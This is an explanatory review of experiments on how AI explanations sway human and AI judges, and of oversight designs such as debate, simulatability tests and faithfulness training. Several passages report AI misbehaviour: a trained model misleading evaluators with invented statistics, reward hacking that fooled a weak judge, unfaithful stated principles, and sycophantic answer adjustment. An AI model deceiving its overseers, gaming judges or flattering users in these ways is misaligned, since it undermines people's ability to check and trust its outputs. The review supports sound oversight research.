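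In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 adults received hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta answered each question and got half of them wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most of them could not solve. Half of those answers were also wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 university students received logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI answered six of the ten questions correctly.

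The table shows how often readers made the right decision without and with an explanation.

| Study and task | Readers right when the AI was right | Readers right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, checking claims | 61%, then 87% | 49%, then 35% |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 67.2%, then 78.2% | 21.8%, then 17.2% |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | 60.4%, then 74.0% | 45.8%, then 42.0% |
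| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | 62.5%, then 89.2% | 27.5%, then 47.5% |

In all four studies, explanations helped readers when the AI was right. In three of them, readers given explanations did worse when it was wrong, with the largest fall, from 49% to 35%, in the 2023 study. But the comparison group in that study saw only the claim, so the fall combines the effect of seeing the AI's wrong verdict with the effect of reading an argument for it. In the later studies, everyone saw the AI's answer, so the figures better isolate the effect of the explanation.

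In a study by Palod and colleagues, an explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 4. They conclude that explanations made people accept answers whether or not they were correct, but the effect on wrong answers was fairly small. Each group had only 25 people judging four wrong answers each, so 4 points is about four judgments, which could easily be chance. The model's raw working text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged.

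Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. The group that read one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers but had lower false trust, because it also accepted many more right ones. Which group seems better at avoiding errors therefore depends on which measure is used.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5, so the average share of correct decisions rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. Both figures are below 50% because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Agreement also isn't always reliance, since someone who already believed the wrong answer would have agreed with Theta without being persuaded.

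Links to sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2% when shown without an explanation. When an explanation accompanied the links, agreement with wrong answers was 76.9%, so the explanation cancelled most of that reduction. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people in other studies inspected the evidence behind links either. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may reflect how curious or careful they were.

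### When readers can see the error

The LSAT experiment shows that an explanation can help people reject wrong answers. Readers' overall accuracy rose from 48.5% with the AI's answer alone to 72.5% with its explanation, above the AI's 60%. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the text. For example, a careful reader can notice when an explanation treats "most managers attended the meeting" as "all managers attended the meeting", even without knowing anything about the company.

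Readers also rated these explanations highest for clarity and understanding, so in this case the most appealing explanations were also the most useful. Readers corrected fewer of the AI's errors, 36.2%, when they were given explanations written by experts. But each group had only 20 students, and even readers given the AI's explanations left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation in words or as a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point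 scale when they saw the explanation.

These puzzles also contain everything a reader needs to check the answer, so being able to check in principle isn't enough. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations are hard to translate back into shapes. They can't be certain this caused the difference, because a different model wrote the explanations for the puzzles.

Some errors are also easier to notice than others. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so differences between the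 questions could account for part of the gap.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in some AI explanations. Each of 800 people read one AI's moral judgment about a picture and a short description, along with its step-by-step reasoning. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% where it included invented details, but in only 39.4% where it left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating. But omissions were also the most common error the researchers found in ordinary outputs from six models.

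These results suggest that training on approval could make errors harder to find even if it didn't make them more common. Wen and colleagues found fewer contradictions in their trained model's arguments for wrong answers, which removed one of the clues that readers use best. A rationale simplified by leaving out a real cause would contain the kind of error that readers are worst at noticing. This is an inference, because Park and colleagues didn't test missing causes.

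Confident wording also reduced how often people reported errors, from 47.0% with neutral wording to 40.5%, without changing how much they trusted the AI. These figures appear to include sound explanations, so part of the fall could reflect fewer false alarms. Measuring only trust would have missed the effect. Trust is also hard to interpret when a study doesn't vary whether the AI is right. For example, *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* measured 750 people's trust in a chatbot's explanation of a diagnosis, but not whether they could recognise a wrong one.

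### Confidence, preferences and usefulness

Preference training depends on what readers say they like, which some of these studies measured. Kim and colleagues asked participants how well Theta's response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. A reward model trained on ratings like these would learn to reward explanations, but not to distinguish accurate ones from inaccurate ones. When the response also included sources, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44, so those ratings contained some information about accuracy.

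Longer explanations can also raise readers' confidence indiscriminately. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure". The longer the explanation, the more confident people were in the answer.

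Steyvers and colleagues tested whether that confidence was justified by calculating how often a person would give a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, but the researchers' analysis suggests this difference is probably not real. The models' internal probabilities scored about 75% to 78%, so they contained useful information about the models' accuracy that the explanations didn't convey.

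Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible, because raters prefer detailed explanations and training could make the explanations too convincing. Another possible cause they suggest is that once a model has written an answer, it produces text that fits that answer. Their experiments can't separate these causes because they didn't compare models before and after preference training.

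Longer responses aren't always worse for readers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged an AI's answers to critical-thinking questions. They recognised an estimated 54% of wrong answers in medium-length responses, compared with 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But only seven answers were wrong, two or three at each length, so the mistakes in the medium-length ones may have been easier to spot.

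*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares preference and usefulness most directly. Fifty participants saw GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some of it with planted errors. They preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also reported more errors in correct reasoning, and they trusted the reasoning highly but were not very willing to check it. If raters had the same preferences, training would favour formats that make reasoning harder to check.

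The ratings that Palod and colleagues collected are less consistent. Readers shown the model's raw working judged its answers less accurately when they found the working helpful. They accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly when they found it helpful, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. Readers shown one-sided explanations judged answers more accurately when they found the explanation helpful, with 59.6% correct compared with 50.0% when they didn't.

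None of these studies used experienced paid raters, who may know common errors better than students or people recruited online. Raters also usually compare two replies, whereas most of these readers saw one. Palod and colleagues found that readers accepted the fewest wrong answers (46.9%) when a single text gave arguments both for and against the AI's answer. A rater who sees two replies with opposite answers also sees arguments for both sides, and may judge better as a result. If both replies give the same wrong answer, the rater sees two arguments for it and none against.

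## Changing what raters see and are asked

Developers who want to keep human raters can change what the raters see, how much time they have and what question they answer. A change helps if it makes raters' choices depend more on accuracy or less on appeal. Most experiments with such changes measured how well people judged answers, so applying their results to simple or purposeful rationales is an inference.

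### Sources, time and stated probabilities

Raters who can check a source should be harder to fool with false details, but only if they have time to read it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) cite a figure of about 89% accuracy on the hard questions in QuALITY for people with the full passage and no time limit. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage for three minutes and were right less than 60% of the time, even before the model's training. That is no better than the 60% Khan and colleagues found for people who saw only the question and two possible answers. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different questions and Wen and colleagues' evaluators also read arguments for wrong answers, but it suggests that a source is of little use to raters who can't read it in time. The reward model also needs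 the source, and Wen and colleagues' reward model never received it.

Links alone are a weak version of this design. In the study by Kim and colleagues, links led people to reject more wrong answers, but most participants never opened one. Developers could instead show the relevant passage beside the reply. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) mentions annotation tools that let people preview cited documents, and recommends giving AI judges access to the documents as well. Raters could still miss omissions, because a source can confirm every cause a rationale mentions without showing that another is missing.

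More time may also reduce the appeal of false purposes, but probably won't remove it.

Stating the probabilities is meant to counter the preference for fewer causes. It worked well in Lombrozo's Experiment 4, where most students then rejected the single disease that was less likely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a similar effect in the first of their three studies of vehicle routes. The simulated vehicle gained points for collecting coins and reaching its goal and lost a point for each move. When the screen showed each route's total, participants' choices followed the totals more closely, although nobody had told them to use them.

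This approach only works if somebody knows the numbers. A repair company may know how often disks and fans fail, but there are no such figures for the causes of Rome's fall. Raters might also trust a wrong figure as readily as a right one.

### Separate scores and expert raters

A rater who gives one overall verdict decides privately how much accuracy matters compared with clarity or tone. If raters score each quality separately, the developer can set the weights. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested separate scoring with 40 general questions. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of each answer, some longer and some shorter. Some were correct, while others had bad grammar or factual errors, including major ones such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

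The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people whom the paper calls experts, and two AI models, one of which was GPT-4. When GPT-4 gave a single verdict, it rated longer answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, by 1206 to 1096 on the Elo scale. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers higher, by 1158 to 993. Crowd workers did not improve significantly. Even when judging accuracy alone, they rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955.

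Separate scores can therefore help a judge who notices errors but gives them too little weight, but not one who misses them. Hosking and colleagues found that a general impression of a reply affects scores for specific faults. They suggest that precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable, trained annotators could reduce part of the problem.

Expert raters may notice more errors than crowd workers. Based on the experts' overall verdicts in Wu and Aji, a correct answer would beat one of the same length with several major errors about 83% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, compared with about 59% based on the crowd workers' verdicts. But the experts had master's degrees from an English-speaking country and were not specialists in the topics, and they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

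Specialist knowledge should help raters most in discounting irrelevant technical detail. It should help less in rejecting explanations that cite a false purpose, which even physical scientists sometimes accept. Specialists are also expensive, and a developer would need different ones for tax law and for laptops.

### Payment, training and wording

A bonus for correct verdicts gives raters a reason to check claims instead of choosing whatever reads well. Developers can mix in a few "golden questions", whose answers they already know, and pay extra to raters who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 90 annotators each did nine tasks, two of them golden questions. Those who answered both correctly were also more accurate on the other seven.

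This comparison shows that golden questions can identify better annotators, but it doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. The seven other tasks also came from preference data, where being correct means agreeing with a recorded preference. If that preference was for an appealing falsehood, the bonus would reward raters for preferring it too. Golden questions about rationales would need answers checked against the facts. Payment also can't make up for a task that is too hard. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct judgments, and the trained model still misled them.

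Training can teach raters which standard to apply. In their second study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught some participants to judge a route by the points it collected and others to judge it by how close its decisions came to the best possible ones. Each group had only ten people, but both kinds of training clearly moved choices towards the standard taught.

The training carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship. People who had learned to add up points kept doing so, but training in the harder standard no longer had a measurable effect on choices. The researchers suspect that the harder training tired participants out. Similarly, training raters to look for missing causes in medical answers may not lead them to do the same with history answers.

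The third study changed only the question. Some participants saw "Which path do you prefer?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" or a question about immediate outcomes. The effects were small, and with nine people per group, only the question about immediate outcomes changed choices significantly. In a follow-up where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, a question designed to promote one standard significantly increased agreement with a different one. Rewording a question is easy, but developers should test the new wording before relying on it. None of these studies involved text, so asking "Which explanation is better supported?" might have a larger or smaller effect on the choice between rationales.

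Developers can also collect the reasons for each choice. In 2024, Just and colleagues trained models to predict machine-written reasons as well as to favour the preferred reply. Some of these models did as well as models trained on the choices alone, with only a third as much preference data. They also padded their replies less and made fewer false statements.

However, the model that wrote the reasons had to guess why each reply had won. If a rater picked the false story about wings because it was familiar, the model might attribute the choice to correct physics, which would reinforce the mistake. Raters can give their own reasons, but these may be mistaken too. One of Wen and colleagues' evaluators cited statistics that the model being evaluated had made up. With a written reason like that, a developer would at least know which claim to check.

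### Debate

When a rater reads one attractive rationale, nobody points out what it omits, and missing steps are the errors readers notice least. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge reads both sides before choosing.

Khan and colleagues tested debate with science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters could read the stories but the judges could not, and the debaters supported their arguments with quotations. A program marked the quotations that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. For comparison, other judges heard from a single advocate, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

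Two later studies tested debate on claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about the disease. The AI systems could cite reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and repeated them with AI judges. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

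| Judges | After a debate | After hearing a single advocate |
|---|---|---|
| People, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |
| AI judges, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% |
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| People, little-known technologies (Carro and colleagues) | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, little-known technologies (Carro and colleagues) | 79.0% | 76.6% |

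People did about ten points better with debate in all three studies, but the evidence is uneven. In the COVID-19 study, the advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream views and a statistically uncertain 5 points for sceptics. Much of the difference arose because the single advocate led people to abandon right answers. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with an advocate, compared with 8.6% of debates.

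In the 2026 study, people in the debate group started out right only 41.3% of the time, compared with 51.3% in the other group. Some of their improvement may therefore be a return towards chance, and their final accuracy was not far above 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before it read anything, and both formats lowered its accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also tried combining several people's judgments. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time after a debate, up from 43.1% before it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further, so developers who use several raters per comparison might do better to keep their votes independent.

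The result most relevant to preference training comes from Khan and colleagues, who had models write several arguments and keep the one that a second model, which couldn't see the story, found most persuasive. With a single advocate, this selection made AI judges less accurate. In debates it made them more accurate, because the debaters defending the right answer gained more from it. In terms of the reward formula, appeal and accuracy went together more often when there was an opponent, so selecting for appeal also favoured accuracy.

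When Khan and colleagues removed verified quotations, AI judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who also saw the arguments. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to depend on verifiable evidence, and warn that without it a debater could invent a different story. That limits debate on questions such as why Rome fell, where both sides could quote real sources and still disagree about causes.

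Debate helps AI judges only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve coding and logic problems while a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution. Compared with having no critic, debate helped in three of five model pairings, cutting the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points. For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange, which would also make the design cheaper to use with people.

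Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model this way on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the known answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

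The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. The judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so a correct answer with bad reasons could still win. To train better rationales, developers would need debates about the reasons, for example whether the laptop's second fault is real.

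Even then, both sides might overlook the same cause, or one side might win because its story is simpler. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having the models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify. Persuasion might then matter less, since the judge would be checking a fact instead of choosing the better speaker.

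### Comparing designs before training

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results don't show which design is best. A developer could compare designs directly by giving raters pairs of rationales, one known to be accurate and one known to be inaccurate. The accurate rationale would have the more appealing form in some pairs, and the inaccurate one would in others.

The slow laptop example can supply both agreeing and conflicting pairs. Suppose a technician has examined many laptops, and each user's message includes test results that point to the true cause. In each pair, one rationale blames a single fault and the other blames two. The pair is agreeing if the technician found one fault, because the simpler rationale is then accurate, and conflicting if the technician found two. For irrelevant neuroscience, the developer could add the same sentence about the frontal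 lobe to the accurate rationale in some pairs and to the inaccurate one in others.

Suppose raters pick the accurate rationale in 85% of agreeing pairs and 55% of conflicting ones. These numbers are invented, as are all those in the table below. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each percentage into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

agreeing pairs: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73 = accuracy weight + appeal weight

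conflicting pairs: ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 = accuracy weight − appeal weight

Half the sum of the two log-odds gives an accuracy weight of 0.97, and half the difference gives an appeal weight of 0.77. Raters in this example respond to accuracy only about 1.3 times as strongly as to appeal. The developer can then try other designs on the same pairs.

| Invented design | Accurate choice, agreeing pairs | Accurate choice, conflicting pairs | Accuracy weight | Appeal weight | Ratio |
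|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 85% | 55% | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Relevant source beside the replies | 90% | 75% | 1.65 | 0.55 | 3.0 |
| Half the usual time | 70% | 52% | 0.46 | 0.38 | 1.2 |

The ratio of the two weights is a better guide than the overall share of accurate choices. Halving the time lowers that share sharply, but mostly because raters choose more randomly, which lowers both weights. The developer could make up for random errors by collecting more comparisons, but this would not change the ratio. Stronger optimisation would not change it either, because a smaller β multiplies both weights by the same factor. If the ratio fell below 1, raters would prefer the inaccurate rationale in most conflicting pairs, and training would amplify that preference.

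The calculation assumes that the two weights add up. A developer can test this with two more kinds of pair. In the ordinary design, the accurate rationale should win about 72% of the time when the two are equally appealing, and the more appealing one should win about 68% of the time when both are equally accurate. If the results are far from these predictions, appeal may be affecting how well raters notice errors, as assertive wording did in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

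The test costs little compared with training a model. With 400 independent choices for each kind of pair, the margin of error on each weight would be about 0.17. But the ratio depends on how subtle the errors are and how strong the appealing feature is, so ratios from different sets of pairs aren't comparable. The ratio also doesn't show how often accuracy and appeal conflict in the model's own replies, or whether a reward model would learn to recognise accuracy from the raters' choices.

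### Keeping rationales clear

Clear writing is appealing too, so a design that reduces the influence of appeal might produce accurate rationales that are hard to follow. There is some evidence for this concern. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model's arguments tended to leave evaluators unsure. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their word limit kept the critic from explaining itself fully, even where more detail might have helped the judge. AI judges did better with quotations alone in Khan and colleagues' study, but the researchers kept the debaters' arguments, partly because people find arguments more natural to read.

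But plain sentences appeal to raters and, unlike irrelevant remarks about the brain, also help readers, so developers don't have to treat everything appealing as a fault. In the matched pairs, both rationales should be equally easy to read, so that the appeal weight measures only the feature under test. Raters can then score clarity separately, and developers can reward it only in rationales that pass an accuracy check. Otherwise, training could reward a false explanation for being easy to understand.

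Clarity can also be judged by whether it helps readers find mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) treats how easily errors can be verified as a separate quality of a model's output. For that paper, 19 students judged answers to mathematics problems, some with a justification and some without. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with logic questions, clear reasons helped readers find mistakes.

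Clarity and accuracy will still conflict when the true explanation is harder to understand than the false one, as with the two accounts of lift. Scoring them separately would at least let the developer, rather than each rater, decide how much clarity to give up for accuracy.

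## Scoring rationales by tests instead of ratings

Even carefully collected ratings depend on how good a rationale seems. A developer can instead give the rationale to a person or another model and measure how well they do a task with it. Researchers have tried three kinds of task, which measure different things.

| Test | The reader's task | What success is evidence of | What the developer needs |
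|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Predict the model's answers to changed questions | The rationale is faithful | Access to the model |
| Usefulness | Answer the question, or a similar one, correctly | The rationale leads readers to right answers | Known answers |
| Checkability | Judge whether the model's answer is right | Errors are easy to find | Known answers |

### Predicting the model's other answers

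Simulatability is how much a rationale helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. Suppose a model blames a laptop's slowness on a clogged fan and gives the fan's noise as its reason. A tester would measure simulatability like this:

1. Record the model's answer and its rationale.
2. Change the question, for example by saying that the fan is quiet.
3. Show a predictor, who can be a person or another model, the original question, the answer and the changed question, but not the rationale. Ask what the model will answer to the changed question.
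4. Ask again, this time including the rationale.
5. Give the model the changed question and compare its real answer with both predictions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out steps 3 and 4 as separate phases, so that the rationale is the only difference between them. The comparison matters because a predictor can often guess the model's answer without help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore report the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

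normalised gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor gets 80 of 100 changed questions right without the rationales and 85 right with them, the gain is 5 points out of a possible 20, or 25%. The rationales might have corrected eight errors and caused three new ones, so rationales with a positive score can still cause errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on two-option questions about health, business and ethics. Most questions described a real record, such as a patient's, and the changed question described another record that differed in one or two features. Five models served as predictors. Every model's rationales raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible gain. The average share of the possible gain was 42.8% for questions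 about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

A rationale can score high and still be inaccurate. Suppose a model's rationale is that an upside-down wing can't lift a plane because only a curved top speeds up the air. A predictor would then expect the model to answer that a wing with identical curves on both sides produces no lift. If the model gives that answer, the rationale passes the test, even though many aerobatic planes fly with such wings.

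The test can, however, catch omissions that raters tend to miss. If the model that blamed the fan had also relied on a disk warning without mentioning it, predictors would mispredict its answer when the tester removed the warning. The test would reveal this omission only if the tester thought to change that fact, so it depends heavily on which changes the tester chooses.

### Misleading and borrowed reasons

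Some rationales misled all five predictors at once. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight and kill four men, and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve and kill the men. A rater who saw only the first answer would have had little reason to doubt the stated principle.

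Part of the shortfall is because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most common answer to each question would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, while the model's rationales achieved 35.6%.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each rationale with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer but had no access to how the first model reached its decision. These replacements produced gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, depending on the family, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own rationales. The researchers treat the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. But the replacements produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, probably because different models weigh facts such as a patient's age in similar ways. A model could therefore score quite well by giving the reasons most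 models would have, whether or not they were its own.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) raises this problem for models that account for people's decisions. A model that predicts choices correctly and then adds a plausible story about each has not explained them. For example, someone who turns down a bet might dislike risk in general or fear losses in particular, and either explanation predicts the refusal. Describing the same bet in terms of gains instead of losses could help separate the two. Wang proposes that anyone who claims to explain a decision should name the mechanism, compare their explanation with weaker ones that predict equally well, and limit the claim to what they tested.

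Wang's argument is about human decisions, but it also applies to a model's explanations of its own decisions. Simulatability tests are stronger than tests that only predict choices, because the tester changes the input and observes the result. Still, two different explanations can predict the same results for every change the tester tried. The comparison with outsiders' rationales is the kind of check Wang recommends, and it leaves a margin of only 1.7 to 4.3 points that could be attributed to self-knowledge.

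### Unexpected behaviour and longer answers

Rationales seem less helpful when a model does something odd. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator searched models' replies to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave 26 out of 30 replies that misdescribed the numbers a piece of code could produce. The code's two parameters were called "max" and "min", which suggested the wrong range. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", only one of 30 replies contained the error.

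The researchers then asked two models to explain such behaviour and gave the explanations to five predictors, but this did not help the predictors. After they trained the models on the investigators' findings, the models' explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because decisions about short records are easier to explain than odd behaviour in long conversations.

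In another of their examples, a model gave an appealing reason for a choice that depended largely on list order. It had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies when the show was first on the list, and its working text gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in four of 30 replies. A rater would probably have accepted the popularity explanation, which cites an inherent property of the show, the kind of reason that Horne and colleagues found people overweight.

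An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with a leading model and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. That is affordable for an audit but expensive for scoring millions of training replies. Tests on fixed sets of questions are cheaper when models make the predictions. Human predictors cost more, though *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and AI judges.

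Free text is harder to score because nobody can predict a long reply word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into claims and checked whether the model's next reply matched them. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explained that a news summary should include the key event, its summary of a different article should include that article's key event. On average, about 80% to 90% of the claims held for news summaries, but only 50% to 60% for medical suggestions.

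These figures have no baseline measured without the explanation, and almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so a model could score well by offering truisms as explanations. The medical figures are also less certain because the software that split the explanations was only 57% accurate. The gap between the tasks still makes sense, since a summary follows general rules that a model can state, whereas medical advice depends on many facts that a short explanation leaves out.

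### Rewarding predictability

A developer could use simulatability as a training reward instead of raters' approval. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with the reasoning that models write before answering. They planted cues in questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the first would answer if the cue were removed. On one dataset, the second model went from detecting a cue's influence in 12% of cases to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

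In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asks whether eating her husband's last donut was a big deal, adding that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and didn't mention her opinion. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate and that it would otherwise answer yes, but that it would adjust its answer to match her view. The trained model was more open about its sycophancy but just as sycophantic. They designed the reward to be neutral about which evidence a model should rely on.

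The training was much less effective beyond planted cues. When the changed questions were more varied, the second model's predictions improved by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, its predictions improved even when it didn't see the reasoning, so the trained model's answers had become more predictable rather than better explained. Training on cues that favoured an answer also helped little with cues that counted against one.

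In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) present a method that can take either route, changing a model's description of itself to match its behaviour or its behaviour to match the description. They had a model describe when it would refuse requests and asked a separate auditor model to predict its refusals. Changing the descriptions raised the auditor's accuracy from 36% to 92%. Changing the behaviour instead cut the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

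Changing a model's behaviour to match its description is useful if the description is a good safety rule, but could be harmful if it is an oversimplified diagnosis. Pres and colleagues note that a model that refused only requests containing the word "bomb", and refused all of them, would be easy to predict but have a poor policy. A model could also make "it's the fan" a faithful rationale by diagnosing a fan problem whenever a laptop is noisy. If developers rewarded both appeal and predictability, people's preference for fewer causes could affect the model's answers as well as its reasons. This is an inference, since neither experiment involved simple and complex causes.

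Developers can reduce the risk by rewarding only changes to the rationale and checking that the answers stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for changes to a model's ordinary replies. The penalty kept the model's behaviour almost unchanged, and the model predicted the effects of edits to its prompts about as well as without it.

### Helping readers with new questions

Usefulness tests measure whether readers reach the right answer, while simulatability doesn't take correctness into account. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, asked people yes-or-no questions, showed them a model's rationale and asked again. They counted a rationale as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. Only about 18% did. After reading another 35%, people gave the wrong answer, and in the remaining cases they were right both before and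 after. A rationale's usefulness was almost unrelated to whether the model had answered correctly.

Any persuasive rationale for a right answer will appear to help a reader who trusts the model. Joshi and colleagues therefore also tested readers on related questions that reworded the original, reversed its answer, or needed similar reasoning. A rationale that only repeats "yes" doesn't help when the answer to the new question is no. Useful rationales helped readers with the new questions too, while unhelpful ones often made them do worse.

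Asking people about every rationale during training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a language model as the reader. For each new question, a rationale scored 1 if it corrected the reader's answer, 0 if the reader was right both with and without it, and −1 if the reader was wrong after seeing it. The most common score across these questions became the reward. In later tests with people, the share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that left people with the wrong answer fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The paper calls the latter rationales misleading, which is too strong for some of them, because some people were already wrong before reading the rationale. The trained model's own accuracy fell by two points.

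These gains were small, perhaps because the reward was only weakly related to usefulness to people. The model was also tiny by current standards. The gain was much larger in Shu and colleagues' experiment on Reddit posts, where training a model to help readers decide clearly worked better than training it on their preferences.

A useful rationale can still be false. One question in the 2023 study was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The model wrote that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. In fact, the movement dates from the early twentieth century and Capone was born in 1899. But the rationale leads to the right answer, yes, and the paper lists it as an example of a useful one. Related questions would catch these errors only if at least one question depended on the dates.

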